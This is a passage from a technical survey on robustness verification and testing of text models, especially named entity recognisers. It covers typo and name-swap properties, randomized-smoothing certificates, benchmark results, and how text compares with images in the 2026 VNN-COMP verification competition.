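| Name | any of 1,000 first names with any of 1,000 surnames | 1,000,000 |
| Legality | any text at all | none, if the decoder enforces it |

At 1,000 sentences per second, the typo check takes about six seconds, the insertion check 21 seconds and the name check 17 minutes. As with templates, each check is a complete proof if the recogniser gives repeatable answers.

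There are soon too many combinations to check. Two typos give about 16 million variants, which take four and a half hours to check. If the sentence names two people and both names can change, there are 10¹² variants, which would take 32 years.

Another option is to restrict the network's input. A recogniser that tags each word without using the others satisfies the typo property automatically. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, trained BERT in this way on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of English news stories. It reached an F1 score of 80.3, compared with 92.5 for BERT with whole sentences. (F1 combines the share of a recogniser's answers that are right with the share of the real names it finds.) The guarantee would therefore lower F1 by about 12 points. A network that also uses the two words on either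 side would be a compromise, since a typo could then affect at most five tags.

### From 160 margins to 10¹⁹ rival sequences

If a recogniser picks each tag separately, proving that all 20 tags in a sentence stay the same requires bounding 20 × 8 = 160 margins, because each tag has 8 alternatives. The verifiers for sentiment models could bound each margin, but a single failure leaves the whole sentence unproved. If a verifier could prove each margin in 99% of cases, independently of the others, it would prove all 160 in only 20% of cases.

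A CRF complicates the comparison because it also scores pairs of neighbouring tags. Suppose the network scores O at 1.4 and I-PER at 1.0 for "Bosque", the last word of the sentence about Wolff. Without a CRF, the recogniser would output O. But if the pair B-PER, I-PER scores 2 and B-PER, O scores 0.5, the CRF selects I-PER by 3.0 to 1.9. A CRF can therefore select the correct tag even when that tag's margin is negative, but it can also carry an error from one word to the next.

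For 20 words there are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, tag sequences, and the predicted one must outscore all the others. A verifier could check this without comparing them one by one. It would first compute, for each word and each rival tag, a lower limit on the predicted tag's lead in P. The pair scores in A are constants, so they need no such limits. Dynamic programming, which extends the best partial sequences one word at a time, could then find the rival sequence with the smallest guaranteed margin in about 3,000 steps. The result would be sound but sometimes too pessimistic, because the lower limits for different words may come from different variants. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for an entity recogniser.

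Subword tokens are also difficult because a typo can turn one piece of a word into three and shift all the later pieces. As with deleted words, the boxes for each position then no longer line up, and the specification has to match tags by word. A verifier could treat each possible number of pieces as a separate case.

Other recognisers score every span of words directly. A twenty-word sentence contains 210 spans. With four entity types plus "no entity", each span's chosen label must outscore four alternatives, so proving that every decision stays the same means checking 210 × 4 = 840 margins. These models can also find names inside names, such as the protein "PU.1" in the DNA name "myeloid PU.1 binding site". Whether an output is legal then depends on which spans are allowed to overlap.

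### When a language model writes the list

Each token a language model generates affects the ones after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with attacks on training data, points out that this makes separate certificates for each token unsound. Each certificate assumes that the earlier tokens stay fixed, but an adversary may change them too.

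Requiring identical text would also be too strict, because a list with Argentina before Wolff is as good as one with Wolff first. The specification should compare sets of entities instead. Inserting a word should not change a plain list of names. If the list gives each name's position in characters, the position of every name after the insertion should increase by the length of the insertion.

A decoder can still enforce part of the specification. If it only allows the model to copy the next input word, open a label or close one, the model cannot output a name that is absent from the text. This guarantee, like legality, requires no analysis of the network.

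### Certificates for two million labels

Image segmentation is the closest task with published certificates, because a segmentation network labels every pixel much as an entity recogniser labels every word. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, certified pixel labels in photographs of street scenes with 2,097,152 pixels each. Their method runs the network on many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise, and takes a vote on the label of every pixel.

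Each vote has a small chance of producing a false certificate. If that chance is at most α for each of N labels, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most Nα (the union bound). For 20 labels and an overall error of 0.05, this leaves 0.0025 per label. Fischer and colleagues mostly used the less strict Holm correction, which sorts the labels by strength of evidence, tests the strongest at 0.05/20 and the next at 0.05/19, and continues until one fails.

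The correction needs few extra copies. Suppose that a certificate requires a vote share above 75%. If the true share were 75% or less, the probability that n copies all agree would be at most 0.75ⁿ. This bound is below 0.05 for 11 copies, so 11 unanimous copies are enough for one label. It is below 0.0025 for 21 copies, which is enough for each of 20 labels. Even for two million pixels and an overall error of 0.001, 100 unanimous copies are enough, because 0.75¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

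Unstable labels are a bigger problem, because if every label has to stay the same, one unstable pixel prevents certification of the whole photograph. Fischer and colleagues therefore let the method abstain on pixels where the vote is not clear enough. In one experiment, it had a certified accuracy of 88% and abstained on 6% of the pixels. The same network without voting was 89% accurate, and one trained without noise was 96% accurate. Certification took 76 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.4 seconds for a single run of the network.

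The method abstains mainly where different objects meet. The equivalent places in a sentence are the edges of names, where abstaining does the most damage. Abstaining only on "Bosque" would leave 11 of the 12 tags in the sentence about Wolff certified but lose one of its three entities.

Later work on images and other data suggests two ways to relax this. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) arranges labels in a hierarchy. A recogniser with such a hierarchy could certify that "Bosque" is part of a name even if the type is uncertain. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) considers many predictions together. If no single typo can change more than three of 20 tags, at least 17 stay the same under any one typo, even if each tag can be changed by some typo.

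Words need a different kind of noise from pixels. Random deletion, as in CERT-ED, would remove words that need tags, so masking seems more suitable. One would keep the word being tagged visible, hide each of the others with probability p, and take a vote on the tag over many random maskings. Huang and colleagues' limit of 1 − p^r on the change in vote share under deletion also holds here if the r edits only alter other words. With p = 0.7, one typo elsewhere can change a tag's vote share by at most 30 percentage points, so any tag with more than 80% of the votes is safe. In a 20-word sentence, only about six of the other 19 words would stay visible, but BERT reached an F1 score of 80.3 with no context, so the recogniser could still be fairly accurate.

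### Tests with unfamiliar names

The main tests of the name property date from 2020 and 2021, so their scores do not describe current systems. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced all the people's names in the CoNLL-2003 test stories with typical names from the 15 most populous countries. They chose 20 names per country and ran the whole test set once for each name. The table gives average F1 scores for people's names.

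| Origin of the new names | LSTM, words only | LSTM, words and characters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| United States, common names | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| United States, difficult names | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

The "difficult" American names include Native American and African American names, and names that could also be places or ordinary words. With Vietnamese names, BERT found only 84.2% of the name tokens, although 98.0% of the tokens it marked as people were correct.

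Results for some names were much worse than the averages. The word-based LSTM scored 37.8 for "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 for "My On". The name property covers every name on the list, so the lowest score matters more than the average. The same runs could have produced small certificates, by counting the places in the text where the recogniser correctly tagged all 20 names.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, built a harder test from OntoNotes, a collection with 18 entity types. They replaced names with others of the same detailed class, for example one big city with another. They also used BERT to replace up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs around the names. These are the F1 scores for three of the six recognisers:

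| Recogniser | Original | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT with CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa with CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

These drops overstate how often an ordinary name would cause an error, because Lin and colleagues kept only replacement names that the tested systems got wrong when the name stood alone, and chose context changes that lowered the LSTM's score. Replacing the letters of names in the training data with random letters raised RoBERTa's score on new names from 63.4 to 66.3, slightly more than swapping in real names did.

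Both experiments suggest that the recognisers relied more on the names themselves than on the context. A better model could use the context more, but the context often doesn't determine the type. When Agarwal, Yang and colleagues hid the names and asked people to infer the types, they failed on most of the examples that a context-only system had got wrong. It is therefore reasonable to require a PER tag for any string after "My name is", but the same requirement for "We saw" would have to be limited to a list of unambiguous names.

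### Tests with misspelt and scanned text

Namysl and colleagues tested recognisers on text with simulated scanning errors and with common misspellings. To make the recognisers more robust, they randomly inserted, deleted and replaced characters in the training data. The table shows F1 scores on the English CoNLL-2003 stories, with the harder of two lists of misspellings. FLAIR is a character-based language model.

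| Recogniser and training | Clean | Scanning errors | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, ordinary | 92.05 | 76.44 | 75.09 |
| FLAIR, noisy data added | 92.56 | 84.79 | 83.57 |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.91 | 68.23 | 65.65 |
| BERT, noisy data added | 90.84 | 79.34 | 75.44 |

The misspelling test was much harsher than the typo property, because it replaced every word for which the list had a misspelling. Still, it suggests that ordinary recognisers violate that property. Noisy training also reduced recognition mistakes on words without noise, and Namysl and colleagues attribute this to the noisy words around them.

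They tried a second training loss that penalises differences between the tag probabilities for a clean sentence and its noisy copy. This resembles the typo property, but it uses random samples, so it doesn't show what the worst typo would do. It performed slightly worse overall than adding noisy data.

In a follow-up, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) generated more realistic errors. They turned 10 million sentences into images, read them back with the text-recognition program Tesseract, and trained a model to imitate its mistakes. On one of the scanned test sets, the F1 score was 84.71 with ordinary training, 88.62 with simple random noise based on Tesseract's errors, and 89.39 with the imitated errors. Accuracy in part-of-speech tagging rose from 86.97% with ordinary training to 93.65%.

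Correcting the text first was less effective. The spell checker Hunspell raised the score on that test set only to 85.80, even though the researchers had added every word of the test set to its dictionary. Natas, a neural correction tool, slightly lowered the score because it had trouble with words in names.

### Finding errors without correct answers

In *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to two FLAIR models and to the services of Microsoft and Amazon. Their program, TIN, changes a sentence in ways that should not change the labels of its names. It may replace a word or phrase outside the names, turn a statement into a question, or shuffle names of the same type. If a name in both versions receives different labels, TIN reports a suspected error.

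In one case, replacing "independent" with "American" changed the label of "BBC News Russian", much later in the sentence, from organisation to miscellaneous. Yu and colleagues inspected 784 reports on BBC news sentences and found a real error in 702 of them. In a sample of 468 errors, 34% were wrong types, 29% wrong boundaries, 20% labels on words that were not names and 17% missed names. These figures are little guide to how often the recognisers fail, since TIN misses any error that stays the same in both versions.

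TIN also tries to repair errors. It replaces a suspicious name with similar ones, such as "CNN News" for "BBC News", and chooses a label by a vote among the replacements' labels. This corrected 1,056 of 1,877 wrong labels but made 313 of 1,951 correct ones wrong, a net reduction in errors of about 40%. Unlike averaging over gender variants for sentiment classifiers, the vote does not guarantee that the two versions will agree afterwards.

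### Language models as recognisers

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to recognise entities. The best reached an F1 score of 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, slightly above the best conventional recogniser in their comparison, at 93.64. The output format made a large difference. These are averages over the eight models on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes:

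| Output format | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The sentence with names in labelled brackets | 91.91 |
| The sentence with XML tags around the names | 91.71 |
| List of names, numbered by occurrence | 91.17 |
| List of names, grouped by type | 90.78 |
| List of names with character positions | 53.91 |

The models were bad at counting characters. An ordinary program can compute the positions exactly from a bracketed sentence, so a developer who needs them can avoid most of these errors without changing the model. The list grouped by type also avoids counting, but it does not show which occurrence of a repeated name an entry refers to.

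Zhan and colleagues also compared the errors of LLaMA 3.1 8B with those of BERT-MRC, an older recogniser. Missed names made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors but only 13.7% of LLaMA's. LLaMA more often gave a name the wrong type or labelled something that was not a name. Neither model invented names or types in this test, though only a constrained decoder could guarantee that.

To test whether the models had memorised the answers, Zhan and colleagues replaced labels such as LOC with arbitrary letters. The average F1 score changed by less than 0.2 points. This result shows that the models did not depend on the usual labels, but the experiment does not test the name property, because the names in the text stayed the same. A model that recognises famous names from its training could pass this test and still miss unfamiliar ones.

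The study did not include misspelt text or swapped names. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 study that tests language models as recognisers in this way. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies TIN's general approach to language models, and TIN's own checks would work on them with little change.

Robustness scores from such tests are hard to compare because researchers usually write their own versions of the text changes, which differ in small ways. *perturber* (2026) provides 68 standard changes. It also measures whether each change preserves the meaning, which exposed two defects in its own code. A fixed catalogue like this could define the permitted variants for proofs as well as tests.

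## How text compares with images in verification tools and competitions

Every summer, developers enter their verification tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, had 13 tools from 11 teams and 30 sets of problems. Only one set, safeNLP, deals with text. All the tools run on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate papers.

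### How the competition works

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The network is a file in ONNX, a standard format for trained models. The specification is in VNN-LIB, a language for stating conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. It describes a counterexample, such as a point in a safeNLP box where "negative" scores at least as high as "positive". A tool proves the property by showing that no such point exists.

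A benchmark is a set of related instances, and its proposers choose the time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. The organisers total each tool's points on a benchmark, then rescale the totals so that the best tool receives 100. A benchmark with a thousand instances therefore counts no more than one with a dozen. The regular track has the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track has the other six.

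### One text benchmark in thirty

safeNLP supplies 1,080 of the 3,618 instances, or 30%, but this figure exaggerates the place of text in the competition. The benchmark has so many instances because each is small and has a limit of only 20 seconds. Its share of the total time is 4%, and its share of the points available in the regular track is also 4%.

At least eleven of the other benchmarks deal with images. The table compares safeNLP with several of them and with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

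| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 |

VGG16 has about 33,000 times as many parameters as a safeNLP network, though some VGG16 instances are easier than expected for a network of that size because they let only one pixel change. VGG16 is a complete classifier that starts from the pixels, while a safeNLP network is the last stage of a system whose encoder has at least 22 million parameters. A safeNLP proof therefore covers at most about 0.02% of that system's parameters.

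One of the new benchmarks, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, appears to use sound and video rather than text, so it is probably not a second language task. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of it, but the name matches *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model with about 20 million parameters that predicts from sound and video whether a speaker has finished talking. Two tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances, so no tool has proved a property on this benchmark so far.

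### What the tools solved

The next table shows the percentage of instances each tool settled correctly, with a proof or a counterexample. A dash means the tool settled none or did not try.

| Tool | safeNLP | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100.0 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 61.5 |
| Vibecheck | 100.0 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 55.5 |
| PyRAT | 96.9 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 83.3 | 35.0 |
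| NeuralSAT | 89.2 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 83.3 | 31.5 |
| Bright | 86.8 | 61.0 | 70.0 | – | – |
| NNV | 83.2 | 52.5 | 45.0 | – | – |
| CORA | 83.1 | – | – | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 76.2 | 16.5 | 17.5 | – | – |

Two tools solved every safeNLP instance, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress among the best verifiers. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude instances that a basic bounding method could already prove, while safeNLP uses a random sample that includes easy cases. The high safeNLP scores therefore do not mean that verification works better for text than for images.

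Of the 1,080 boxes, 418 have a proof and 662 contain a counterexample. The text classifiers therefore give the wrong label somewhere in 61% of the boxes, and a tighter verifier could not change that. But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which need not be the embedding of any sentence.

SuperSimple, a minimal baseline built by co-organiser Konstantin Kaulen, helps to separate the easy part of the benchmark from the hard part. It runs an attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without branch and bound. The attack found all 662 counterexamples, but the bounds gave only 161 of the 418 proofs. The other 257 boxes needed tighter methods, even though the networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units.

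### The limits of image verification

The two vision transformers in the competition are also small, with two and three layers. They correctly classify only about 60% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255 under the specification, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

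These networks also use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, so it only multiplies each input by a constant and adds another. This avoids the division by an uncertain number that caused Shi and colleagues so much trouble.

Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, far more than any other tool. The benchmark is a poor test of this claim because its designers had removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample, so a faulty program that always answered "proved" might have received the same score. Act's result may be correct, but the tool also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

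Among transformers, the text networks are not clearly smaller than the image networks. The largest text transformers in the BuFFeT experiments have six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. A standard attention layer of that width has about a million weights, over ten times as many as either vision transformer has in total. However, the BuFFeT proofs cover changes to one word's vector, while the ViT proofs cover changes to all 3,072 colour values at once.

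Certified accuracy on images remains low when larger changes are permitted. One of the best certified CIFAR-10 networks has a clean accuracy of 57.19%, but its certified accuracy is 35.49% when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. α,β-CROWN left 1.34% of the images undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy to at most 36.83%, and most of the gap must come from the network and its training.

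The verifier is more of a limitation at 2/255, where a wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.28% and 14.33% of the images are undecided. Jia and colleagues' 74.2% on film reviews is higher than any of these figures, but guessing gives 50% on a task with two labels and only 10% on CIFAR-10. Synonym swaps and colour changes also have no common scale.

### Which text architectures the tools support

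The next table combines the tool descriptions that each team supplied for the competition report with the documentation of auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN runs on. "Claimed" means the developers list the feature or provide an example of it. "Shown" means the tool solved at least some ViT instances, which include softmax. A dash means neither source gives evidence of support, though the tool may still support the feature.

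| Tool | Word embeddings | Softmax | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | claimed | shown | claimed |
| PyRAT | – | shown | claimed |
| NeuralSAT | – | shown | – |
| NNV | – | – | claimed |
| CORA | – | – | – |

None of the competition descriptions mentions layer normalisation or variable text length. Marabou, which Casadio and colleagues used for sentence vectors, did not enter in 2026.

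α,β-CROWN has the best-documented support for text. The documentation of auto_LiRPA includes commands for training and verifying a transformer and an LSTM as language classifiers, and trained models to download. It does not follow that the tool can verify any text model someone downloads. As auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains, users have to write their own bounding rules for operations that the library does not cover.

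The competition has not tested the claims about recurrent networks, because none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains one. NNV's team listed every regular benchmark, including ViT, but the ViT results do not include NNV, which means that it timed out on every instance. *NNV3* (2026), which describes the latest version, lists eight types of network, including recurrent and graph networks but not transformers. The NeuralSAT team, by contrast, is working on transformers through ZonoGPT, which is aimed at large GPT models.

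Verifiers can often work around missing support for embeddings and variable-length input. An embedding layer is a lookup table, so verifiers usually start after the lookup and take a region of vectors as input. Each specification concerns one sentence, so the network can have a fixed number of positions unless the permitted edits insert or delete words.

### Comparing two copies of a network

The first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, removed this restriction. A specification can now include several networks, or several copies of one. This makes it possible to state the directional property from the first section even when the original text varies. A counterexample consists of two inputs, X and X′, such that

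X lies in S, X′ is X with an insult added, and p(X′) > p(X) + 0.1,

where p is the positive score.

Previously, researchers had to merge the two copies into one larger network, so the verifier analysed a file that nobody deployed and could not reuse one copy's bounds for the other. In the new version, "equal-to" marks two copies as the same network, and "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights. Researchers could use "isomorphic-to" to check whether a compressed sentiment classifier always gives the same label as the original.

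Specifications can also refer to values inside a network, which could help with the embedding gap in safeNLP. If one file contained both the encoder and the classifier, a specification could require the sentence vector to stay in the box under every permitted edit. Proving this would still require bounds for the encoder.

A specification can list the vectors of a word's allowed synonyms exactly, without enclosing them in a box. For a 20-word review with six choices per word, it can require the input at each position to equal one of six vectors. With 300 numbers per vector, this takes 20 × 6 × 300 = 36,000 equations, although the specification covers 6²⁰ reviews. The verifier may still enclose the choices in boxes to compute its bounds, but this affects only the precision of the proof, not the meaning of the specification.

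Texts of different lengths are still awkward to compare. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives every input a fixed shape, and two copies of a network marked as equal must take inputs of the same shape. Comparing a 20-word sentence with a 21-word version would require adding a blank position to the shorter one, and the network would have to handle blanks correctly.

The leading tools can already use some of these features. One new benchmark compares pairs of collision-avoidance networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 46 of its 50 instances and found counterexamples in the other four. Another benchmark tests whether an output always moves in the required direction, and four tools found counterexamples in all 50 instances. No one has yet submitted a text benchmark that compares two copies of a network.

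### Wrong answers

In the regular track, eight tools gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong. The early prototype Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA one each. Most came from the text benchmark, including 661 of Agate's, 86 of NeuralSAT's and 54 of nnenum's.

These numbers include both false proofs and cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's developer found a last-minute bug that had produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP could be of either kind. Together with its 573 valid counterexamples, they total 659, just below the 662 instances that have a counterexample.

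A rule change may have contributed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted region, but in 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. Attacks often find counterexamples on the edge of a box-shaped region, where rounding the last digit can put them outside it.

NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points on safeNLP but lost 12,900 for its 86 errors, so its score for the benchmark was zero. If it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have received 89 of the 100 points, enough to overtake PyRAT for third place overall.

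Some false proofs may also go unnoticed. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, so a false proof stands if nobody finds one. The benchmark SoundnessBench tests for false proofs using hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT made eight errors on it, and α,β-CROWN made its only error there. No such test exists for text, although two tools gave complete and matching results on safeNLP, which is reassuring. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

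### Rounding

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers often run networks with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Suppose a network computes its margin as

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct result. Two programs can therefore produce different results for the same network if they perform its operations in a different order.

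Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors can still matter near the boundary between two labels. The organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives full points, but a tool that reported a proof is not penalised for that counterexample.

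VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption explicit. A user who gives a network's numbers the type "float32" requests a result for 32-bit arithmetic. The type "real" permits exact arithmetic, so the result may not hold when the network runs. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

### Splitting a proof between graphics processors

Verifying a network takes much more memory than running it. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to split the memory load across two graphics processors with two techniques used to train large models.

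Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculations between processors. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, it reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid constant communication between the processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds with plain intervals. This made almost no difference for the shallowest networks. For the deepest one they tested, the bounds were still sound but moved by more than 750, which would make them useless for proving a margin of ordinary size.

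Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights across processors. Each processor assembles one layer's weights when it needs them, then discards them. The bounds are identical to those computed on one processor, and peak memory for wide networks fell by 34–39%.

However, this saving nearly disappears with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope α of the lower line for each ReLU unit and has to store separate slopes for the many subproblems it handles together. In one test on a network for handwritten digits, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights therefore did not reduce peak memory, which rose slightly from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per processor.

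The result most relevant to text is for a vision transformer from the competition. The model's weights took up only 0.3 megabytes, but verification needed 1,020 megabytes on each processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also had to fix three errors because the software had recorded array shapes for a single input and failed when branch and bound processed several inputs together. They conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among the processors. Until someone does this, adding processors in this way will not let branch and bound handle much larger text transformers.

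### Why text has fallen behind

The most basic cause is that text is discrete. Developers can verify the image network they deploy directly over a box of pixel values, but for text they first have to choose which edits to allow, which embedding to use and what shape the region takes. The safeNLP team found that earlier studies had made these choices differently, which made their results hard to compare.

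This has also delayed agreement on benchmarks. Image researchers can use a standard dataset such as CIFAR-10 and a standard limit on pixel changes such as 2/255. The most common dataset in text verification is IMDB, but film reviews have no clear connection to safety, so the safeNLP team chose questions to chatbots instead. As a result, the competition has no sentiment benchmark. Developers can see which image networks their tools fail on, but they get no such feedback about sentiment classifiers or entity recognisers.

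Demand from regulated industries is a third cause. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last, and its researchers explain that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance methods to win regulatory approval. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows engineers how to verify all the competition's collision-avoidance properties. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so experts can say what the output should be over large regions of the input space. The networks are also small enough for a verifier to analyse completely.

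Regulation cannot fully explain the focus on images, because most image benchmarks use research datasets rather than products. Convenience is probably a bigger reason for those benchmarks. Chatbot disclosure laws also create some demand for text verification, and the safeNLP team argues that developers should formally guarantee the disclosure if possible.

Lack of software is becoming a less convincing explanation for the gap between text and images. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it came second in both competition tracks with no wrong answers. Adding operations for text may therefore be quicker than it used to be, though each new bounding rule still has to be sound.

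Someone could submit a harder text benchmark in existing formats. Jia and colleagues' convolutional sentiment network uses standard operations, and a 200-word review with 300 numbers per word has 60,000 inputs, fewer than VGG16 has. Entity recognition would not need an unusually large output either. A recogniser with nine tags produces 180 scores for a 20-word sentence, whereas the competition's YOLO network, which locates objects in pictures, has 21,125 outputs. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 YOLO instances, but those proofs require only one correct detection to stay correct, while a guarantee for a whole sentence would require every tag to stay correct.
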